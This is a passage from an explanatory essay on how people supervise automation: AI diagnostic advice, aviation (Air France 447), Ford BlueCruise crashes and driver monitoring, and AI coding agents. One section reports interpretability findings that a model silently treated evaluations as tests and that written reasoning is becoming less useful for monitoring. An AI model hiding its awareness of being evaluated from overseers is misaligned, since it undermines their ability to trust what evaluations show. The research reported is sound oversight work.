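| Who was right at first | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

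When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct one. For instance, a citation might accurately describe the usual treatment for a disease the patient does not have. Checking that citation is easy but does not expose the error. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them, so the table does not prove that the citations changed their minds.

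Paying attention to citations was still sensible on average. Among 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The figures imply that CORA was right in about 87% of all the physicians' cases, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians working with AI outperformed those using conventional resources but were not reliably better than the AI alone.

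So if the only goal is average accuracy, doctors may be checking too much. But a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge to catch the model's errors gains little if she accepts them whenever they come with a plausible source. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how serious errors are. It would rise under a policy that avoided ten trivial mistakes but added a fatal one.

### What can be read from inside a model

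A model's step-by-step reasoning can help a doctor even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, because she can treat it as an argument and check each step against the scan and her medical knowledge. But if she wants to know the system's state, for example to predict when the model will fail next, the reasoning must also accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

A language model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The model computes the answer by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers. The written reasoning is part of its output, and the model can use it as working notes, but nothing guarantees that every influence on the answer appears there. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier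 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, reading their reasoning may reveal less about them.

Researchers are therefore trying to read the activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

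The team used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some translations indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its written output did not mention this. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that the rate of these signs exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% in ordinary use, where they were presumably false alarms. In seven of the ten, the model's written output never mentioned being tested. The signs also became more or less common, as expected, when researchers altered the model's activations or made the tests more realistic. This is better evidence for the translations than their plausibility, because it shows that they depend on something inside the model.

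But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The translator is itself a language model, so it can produce a fluent description that is wrong, leaving the reader with the same problem as the doctor with a wrong diagnosis. Lindsey still thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because models may put less of their thinking into writing. His team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, towards research that can help with safety sooner. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

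Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He thinks earlier researchers believed networks were inherently tangled because they misread ordinary design problems, most of which can be fixed. If his working hypothesis is right, engineers might be able to trace a diagnosis to the features of the scan that produced it. A radiologist would still need an explanation she could check faster than she could read the scan herself.

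## What happens when the operator must take over

When a machine stops working in the middle of a task, its operator has to notice the problem, work out what state the machine is in, choose an action and carry it out, all while the process keeps moving. A pilot may have a minute to do this, and a driver in a hands-free car only a few seconds. A radiologist who doubts a model's advice has more freedom, because she can set it aside and read the scan herself.

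Suppose the steam supply to a heated tank weakens, and the automatic controller shuts down because it can no longer hold the temperature. The table compares an operator who was supervising the controller with one who was already running the tank by hand.

| Step | Operator controlling by hand | Operator supervising the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Sees within seconds that the needle is not responding | Learns of it from an alarm or at her next check |
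| Work out the state | Knows how far open the valve is and how long the temperature has been falling | Has to find out both |
| Choose an action | Tries what worked a few minutes ago | Has to recall a procedure she may never have used |
| Carry it out | Makes small, practised adjustments | May overshoot and then overcorrect |

An operator who takes over from an automated system is at a disadvantage partly because she has lost track of the process and partly because she is out of practice. Researchers can study loss of awareness separately by testing people who have just learned a task, since their skills have not had time to fade. They can study loss of skill by testing pilots who know in advance that they will fly by hand, because these pilots may be out of practice but are not caught off guard.

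### How automation slows a takeover

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. They varied how much control participants kept over the decisions, then made the expert system fail.

After the automation failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept more control also kept more awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the alternatives, so she learns why one is better. If she only has to approve a suggested route, she can glance at the same map and move on without comparing them.

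The delay measured in this experiment matters more when the operator has less time to act. An extra ten seconds would make little difference to a ship's navigator in open water but could be fatal to a driver.

More automation does not always reduce awareness. In the experiment described in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people's awareness of a dynamic control task tended to improve as automation increased. They also reported a higher workload, so perhaps the automation kept them busy enough to stay involved.

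### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps people more when it works and hurts them more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

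Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The team ranked these from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the results rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means they fell with every increase.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
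| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 | 12 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but results varied between experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments and rose in two, while four found no effect. The table is also based on rankings, not the size of the differences, so it does not show how much worse people performed after a breakdown.

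The trade-off was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. One aid might show an air traffic controller which aircraft are on course to collide, while another chooses which one she should turn. Across the six experiments that included both kinds of automation, the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. The second figure calls for caution because only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. But it fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who still chooses the action has to keep thinking about the situation.

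More automation can still be worthwhile despite this trade-off. If it saves b minutes whenever it works and loses c minutes whenever it fails, it saves time overall as long as the probability of failure is below b/(b + c). For example, if it saves one minute when it works and loses 500 when it fails, it saves time overall if it fails less than about once in 500 uses. When a failure could kill people, the harm is enormous, so failures must be far rarer for the automation to be worthwhile.

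### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect among licensed operating crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

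Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted level-of-automation models for some time, and in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) they traced their disillusionment to their own control-room studies. They had also argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and that predicting performance in complex systems from earlier experimental data is impractical.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the lumberjack effect. The failure in the simulator was a valve that did not close, while the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference.

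They also objected to how the study measured awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When the crews rated how far out of the loop they were, their answers fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' performance had not suffered.

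The point about the valve is the most damaging. Better software should help the crew when the plant fails and the software still works, but if the software fails, they have to manage without it. Control-room crews may face both situations, and the study is useful evidence about the first but provides little evidence about takeovers. However, the critics are right that most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students doing simplified tasks, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance to complex workplaces is still an open question. The question matters in practice because economic pressure is pushing designers of advanced reactors towards more automation, according to *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025).

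### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The details here come from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents.

At about 02:02 the captain left the cockpit to rest. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, on autopilot, in cloud and slight turbulence. The copilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and his colleague in the captain's seat had 6,547. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling.

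A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

| Time | Since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:16 | 11 seconds | His colleague says, "we've lost the speeds" |
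| 02:10:36 | 31 seconds | The left display shows the correct speed again, 223 knots, about 50 less than before |
| 02:10:51 | 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins. The copilot selects full thrust and again pulls the nose up |
| About 02:11:06 | 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 02:11:42 | 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
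| 02:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew had less time than the last row suggests. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft went beyond the limits within which it could keep flying. BEA found that from then on, each second required a more forceful correction.

The copilots knew at once that something was wrong, because a loud alarm sounds when the autopilot disconnects. Closer monitoring would have gained them a second or two at most. But the alarm drew their attention to the autopilot rather than to the airspeed readings, which were much less noticeable.

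The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed, but they did not display a message about it. The crew saw only a rapidly changing list of the systems that had switched off as a result. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

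The engines were also at a thrust setting that the pilots had not chosen. Just before the failure, the automatic thrust system had reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly. When the system disconnected, thrust locked at that setting. The engines were turning at 84% of their reference speed, and level flight needed 95%. The copilot released the lock after about 13 seconds, but by then the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute and losing speed.

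He also had misleading guidance. The bars that show a pilot where to point the nose vanished and reappeared several times. Shortly before the continuous stall warning, they came back in a mode for climbing at 1,400 feet a minute, and neither pilot mentioned the change. The BEA thinks he may have followed them, believing they would keep him at his cruising altitude.

The stall warning later became misleading. Its software treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right response to the stall, the measurements became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

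Neither copilot called for Air France's unreliable-airspeed procedure, which included switching off the guidance bars. The copilot at the controls reduced thrust, as he might if he thought the aircraft was too fast, and then applied full thrust, as he might for the opposite danger, a stall. He may also have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off, which would be far too steep at high altitude.

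The aircraft had begun to roll, and the copilot moved the control stick almost from one side to the other, which kept the aircraft rolling. He also pulled back too hard. His colleague could not easily see these movements, but he noticed the climb and told the copilot several times to descend. The BEA considered these instructions imprecise but sufficient for the moment. The copilot lowered the nose, though not enough to stop the climb, and his colleague went back to looking for the fault and calling the captain.

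The captain knew less about the state of the aircraft than either of them. He had less than three minutes to catch up, during which the aircraft lost about 2,000 feet every ten seconds. He had to ask what had happened, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything.

Wickens uses the crash as an example of people intervening wrongly or too late because they don't understand what automation is doing when it fails. Much of this fits that account, but the account does not fully explain the climb. When the autopilot disconnected, the control system would still have kept the aircraft roughly level if nobody had moved the stick forward or back. The copilot needed to restore the thrust, steady the wings gently and leave the nose where it was. The BEA could explain his first pull as a startled reaction, but could only list possible reasons why he kept pulling.

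Other crews had lost their airspeed readings while cruising. BEA found that they never carried out the emergency actions for unreliable airspeed either, and that almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. None of the known cases involved a large departure from the flight path. The Air France crew's confusion was therefore fairly typical, though their sustained climb was unusual.

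### Losing skill

The copilot may have handled the aircraft roughly because he had never learned the skills he needed, rather than because his skills had faded. According to BEA, neither copilot had been trained in flight to fly by hand at high altitude. Air France's own safety review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities. Long flights also provide little practice. The more experienced copilot had made six landings in three months, and he had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his licence for the aircraft up to date. Bainbridge had predicted that later generations of operators would lack manual skills.

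*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. All had once trained extensively in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised it, even occasionally.

The pilots' physical control of the aircraft was good. When they followed a programmed route by hand, using only the basic instruments, they went off course on one of 48 assignments during the arrival. They sometimes did worse with partial automation. After abandoning a landing, they strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with automatic thrust and guidance bars on, compared with two of 32 with neither.

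Pilots in a study by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with tasks that required keeping track of the flight. When the researchers took away the navigation computer, the pilots had to find their way with charts and radio beacons.

| Task | Pilots who did it correctly |
|---|---|
| Tune the equipment to a beacon | 15 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 15 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 12 of 16 |
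| Stay above the minimum altitude for the approach | 13 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 9 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 10 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, as the first two rows show. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, all of which the computer normally does for them.

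The researchers also blocked the airspeed system, much as ice had probably done on the Air France flight, and switched off the automatic messages that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also followed the false readings until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, as the Air France copilot should have done, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

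The 747 pilots' performance looks like skill loss, but Casner and colleagues did not measure how well the same pilots had performed earlier in their careers. The researchers rely partly on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. Those pilots kept most of their physical skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. The 747 pilots had not stopped flying, so automation seems a plausible cause of a similar pattern. But none of them still practised navigating by beacon, so the study could not compare them with pilots who did.

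Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on and 5% of the time when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76).

The researchers suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills sharp by following what the computer does, and that those who let their minds wander get out of practice. If so, pilots who repeatedly lose awareness in flight gradually lose skill as well. However, the study covered only 16 pilots in a single session, and the results would look much the same if some pilots were just less attentive, both when supervising and when flying by hand.

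Practice did not clearly help pilots handle these failures. Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better with any of the simulated faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Both Air France copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise had none of the warning messages that filled their screen over the Atlantic, and BEA thinks this may explain why they did not connect the real failure with the procedure they had learned.

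## Partly automated cars and the systems that watch their drivers

In partial driving automation, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver must watch the road, spot hazards and take over whenever the car fails to respond. The driver often has only seconds to act. Airline pilots practise taking over from their automation, but a driver may have had only an owner's manual to learn from.

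Ford's version, BlueCruise, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with a system that holds the car in its lane. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Fords using this mode hit stationary vehicles, killing three people.

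Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. A separate emergency braking system works at any speed above 3 mph, but Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect such systems to recognise a stationary car reliably at night and at highway speed.

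The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph rule. A driver whose car has often braked for stopped traffic at 50 mph therefore has good reason to expect the same at 70. Her speedometer shows which side of the limit she is on, but that doesn't help if she has never heard of the limit. Many Ford owners have been surprised in this way. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, describes a pattern of complaints that the cruise control unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. (NHTSA gives the limit as 62 mph.)

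### How the car watches the driver

Because the driver has little to do, the car checks that she is still paying attention. In the Ford, a camera on top of the steering column films her face, and software estimates the direction of her gaze from her eyes and head. The software assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, central touchscreen, instrument display or footwell, and counts her as attentive only when she is looking at the windscreen.

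A timer runs while the driver looks away from the windscreen, and looking back for 0.2 seconds resets it. After five seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument display and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at that display, the chime waits another three seconds. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

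The system looks only for distraction. Ford did not design it to detect drowsiness, alcohol or drugs.

### Two fatal crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E out of San Antonio, Texas, in hands-free mode. The touchscreen was giving him directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane ahead. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

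The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving the same model through roadworks in Philadelphia, also in hands-free mode. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had parked his Hyundai behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, and both men died. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The car's sensors detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact.

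The NTSB estimates that the woman's blood alcohol was roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and a blood test also found the active chemical in cannabis. A camera image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark, phone-like object at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone.

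At 74.7 mph, a car travels 33.4 metres every second, so it covers 67 metres during a two-second glance at a screen. To stop, a driver travelling at v metres per second needs a distance of about

d = 1.5v + v²/2g

The first term is the distance the car travels while she reacts, assuming she takes 1.5 seconds. The second is the braking distance, assuming a deceleration of 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), the hardest braking such a car can normally manage on a dry road. The table compares their sum with the distance at which the stopped vehicle came into view.

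| | San Antonio, 74.7 mph | Philadelphia, 72.4 mph | Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in a two-second glance | 67 m | 65 m | 40 m |
| Distance needed to react and stop | 107 m | 102 m | 51 m |
| Distance at which the stopped vehicle came into view | 396 m | 160 m | 160 m |
| Time to spare before the driver had to start reacting | 8.7 s | 1.8 s | 5.4 s |

The Philadelphia driver may have had even less time, because a car ahead of her could have blocked her view of the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them. At her speed, a five-second timer could not have protected her if she had looked away at the wrong moment. Driving at the speed limit would have tripled her time to spare. The NTSB also concluded that the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

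The San Antonio driver's car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before it. The second warning came early enough to give him almost five seconds to recognise the Honda and start reacting, but the warnings did not keep his attention on the road.

### How much was over-reliance?

The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to over-reliance on automation. The evidence is stronger for the San Antonio crash. The driver was sober as far as police could tell, had owned the car for nearly 12,000 miles, and understood how BlueCruise worked. The camera data also show where he was looking, so investigators did not have to infer his inattention from the crash alone. But drivers without automation also crash while reading directions, so the data cannot show that he would have looked up more often if he had been steering.

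Alcohol, phone use and speeding could explain the Philadelphia crash without any over-reliance on the automation. The NTSB infers over-reliance because the driver had received an earlier distraction alert and seems to have held her phone in a way that would have avoided more. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much the automation added to the effect of the alcohol. The automation may have encouraged her to use the phone, but it also kept her in her lane while she was drunk, which could have prevented a different crash.

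The car's design played a part in both crashes. The NTSB lists the Ford's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. In the Philadelphia case, it criticises Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise without the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Even with that feature on, drivers can set the cruise control to 20 mph above the limit.

### What the monitoring system missed

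During the last five seconds in San Antonio, the driver looked at the touchscreen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer, and the monitoring software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, even though he had spent four of the five seconds looking away.

None of his looks at the screen in those five seconds lasted longer than two seconds, the most that NHTSA's design guidelines recommend for a single glance. But he saw too little of the road between them, and a driver on an empty highway at night does not expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites an experiment on unexpected hazards in which people briefly viewed road scenes, of which only 1% contained a hazard. They missed the hazard 57% of the time, even though it was sudden and obvious.

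Under the reset rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an hour without receiving an alert. His eyes would be off the road 96% of the time.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter requirements for its top ratings:

| | Ford in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
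| Limit on repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Detects a phone at the top of the wheel | No | Yes |

The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in roughly the last half-minute. A car that met the European limit on short looks would probably have warned him again. But if he had looked at the road for two seconds between his two alerts, the count would have restarted, and the extra warning might have come too late. Under the three-second limit, his last alert would have come at least two seconds earlier.

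The gaze-tracking software had a different weakness involving phones. In November 2024, investigators sat a man of similar height to the Philadelphia driver in a parked Mach-E, in the position shown in the crash image. They recorded how the software classified his gaze as he looked at several markers, with and without a phone in his hands.

| Where he looked | How the software classified it |
|---|---|
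| Markers on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |

The software judged the direction of his gaze fairly well, usually recognising when he was looking just below the windscreen. But a camera facing the driver cannot see an object between the steering wheel and the windscreen, so when he read his phone there, the software treated him as watching the road. The test involved one person in a stationary car, so it shows that this mistake can happen, but not how often.

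Detecting the phone would solve only part of the problem, because the laboratory studies found that people can look straight at a display without taking it in. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues in which drivers had their eyes on a hazard and their hands on the wheel but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. A gaze camera would have classified those drivers as attentive.

### The NTSB's recommendations and Ford's response

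The NTSB wants NHTSA to require monitoring systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time their alerts to keep glances away short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. It also wants Ford to allow less speeding and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, because drivers can currently turn it off. The NTSB can only recommend changes. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford and the government to reply within 90 days.

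Ford promised to take the recommendations seriously. CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes* quotes a company statement that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes. But in San Antonio, the driver with alcohol in his blood was in the Honda. David Shepardson quotes a more carefully worded version, in which Ford says that one of the two Ford drivers was impaired.

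The main criticism applies even if nothing broke. The timer reset when Ford had designed it to, and the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at a speed where Ford had designed it to do so. According to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*, the board concluded that the crashes would still have happened with updated software.

Advertising may also have misled drivers. Fortune's *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (2026) reports that the board's hearing included a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. Her car would have started warning her within five seconds.

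### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Two crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more or less dangerous overall. There is good evidence that collision warnings and emergency braking reduce crashes, but a 2024 study described by the NTSB found no sign that adding automated steering reduces them further. In the study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, allowing for differences such as headlight quality.

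The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The comparison was also between cars with and without the feature, whether or not it was switched on. People drive cars with the feature by hand much of the time, which would make any benefit or harm harder to detect.

Crash reports to NHTSA seem to be a more direct source, but the totals depend partly on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report serious crashes in which partial automation was active within the previous 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35, which does not mean that Teslas are 70 times as dangerous. Tesla's cars automatically send the company data that reveal many of its crashes, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

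The reports also leave out how far people drove with the system on, so nobody can use them to calculate a crash rate. Even a rate could mislead, because drivers tend to use these systems on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A fair comparison would need manual driving on the same roads under the same conditions.

### Do better alerts change what drivers do?

Studies of real driving consistently find that drivers use phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer at a time, when partial automation is on. In a 2024 survey of owners of three makes, 12% to 52% of drivers, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. These results match the laboratory finding that people shift their attention away from whatever seems to need it least.

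Alerts can briefly bring a driver's eyes back to the road or her hands back to the wheel, but it is less clear that they keep her engaged. Older systems check for a slight force on the steering wheel instead of using a camera. In a 2025 study cited by the NTSB, drivers using such a system got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at highway speed. Many of them apparently used the warning as a cue to touch the wheel rather than trying to avoid it. The Royal Majesty's officers had similarly used their alarm as a substitute for checking.

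The first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The Tesla's Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

A camera is an improvement, because where a driver looks is a better sign of her attention than whether she is touching the wheel. But the San Antonio driver responded to both of his alerts and still looked at the road too little. Stricter rules should at least make that harder. They could also annoy some attentive drivers into switching the system off, which might or might not reduce safety.

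Another approach is to give drivers more to do. Some systems share the steering, so drivers can nudge the car within its lane without switching off the automation. These systems hold the lane less precisely, and research suggests that this keeps drivers more engaged because they notice the imperfections. Shared steering does little for drivers whose cars let them take their hands off the wheel. Ford's system also lets drivers nudge the car within its lane, but neither driver was doing so before the crashes.

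### What regulators have done

NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024 and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis in January 2025, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. By then it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents across Ford models with BlueCruise or its hands-on equivalent. In the analysis, NHTSA is examining both the system and drivers' ability to respond in situations the system cannot handle. In the spring of 2026, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to CBT News.

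After a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver had been playing a game on his phone, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA evaluate Tesla's Autopilot for safety defects. In March 2026 the NTSB still listed that recommendation as open, though it considered NHTSA's response acceptable so far.

American rules still set no performance standard for driver monitoring, while the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. In 2025 NHTSA also dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record data about their partial automation. From September 2029, a new emergency braking standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At the speeds of the two Fords, the standard will require the brakes to activate but not to slow the car by any set amount. The NTSB calculated that a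 car traveling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the last point where it could have stopped from 62 mph. A crash at that lower speed is far less likely to kill.

### Removing the driver

If people are bad at supervising cars, another option is to build cars that do not need supervision. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In the company's own analysis, its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

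That is strong evidence that a car can be safer than the average driver without anyone ready to take over, at least where Waymo operates. The result depends on how the company chose its human comparison, and it is weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have slightly more than one fatality per 100 million miles, so comparing death rates reliably takes a very large amount of driving.

Waymo's result includes no supervised cars, so it does not show that supervised systems are more dangerous than ordinary driving. It also does not show that BlueCruise would be safer without a driver. Waymo designed its cars to handle every situation they meet or to stop safely. Ford's BlueCruise ignores stationary vehicles at highway speed and relies on the driver to notice them, so removing the driver would remove the only protection against a known weakness.

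Waymo's driverless cars have had trouble at freeway construction sites. An attentive driver in a partly automated car could take over there, but the Philadelphia driver had passed several signs for the roadworks before she hit the Hyundai at 72.4 mph.

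## Supervising AI agents that write code and act on computers

An AI coding agent can stop and wait for its operator, whereas a driver has only seconds to act when a car's automation fails. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out many steps of a task itself. For example, a developer might use one to add refunds to a billing program. The agent reads the existing files, writes a plan, edits the code, runs tests and corrects the code until they pass. It pauses for the developer's permission before running any command that its settings do not already allow. At the end, the developer reviews the code and decides whether to keep it.

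*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an interview study that found developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. Reviewing the code is not enough, because a command the agent runs can delete data or send it to another computer without changing the code.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Some of these actions were probably harmless, but an action that leaks customer records can't be undone. Developers can usually undo a change to the code, because version-control software keeps earlier copies. Many developers may therefore be most careful with the part of the agent's work that is easiest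 to reverse.

### Why an agent's state is hard to follow

Knowing an agent's state means knowing its current plan, what it has read and changed, and whether it is about to exceed the developer's instructions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why this is difficult. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and code faster than a person can read them. Some systems also use separate models to plan, act and evaluate. The developer may then be unable to find out even why the agent chose a particular tool.

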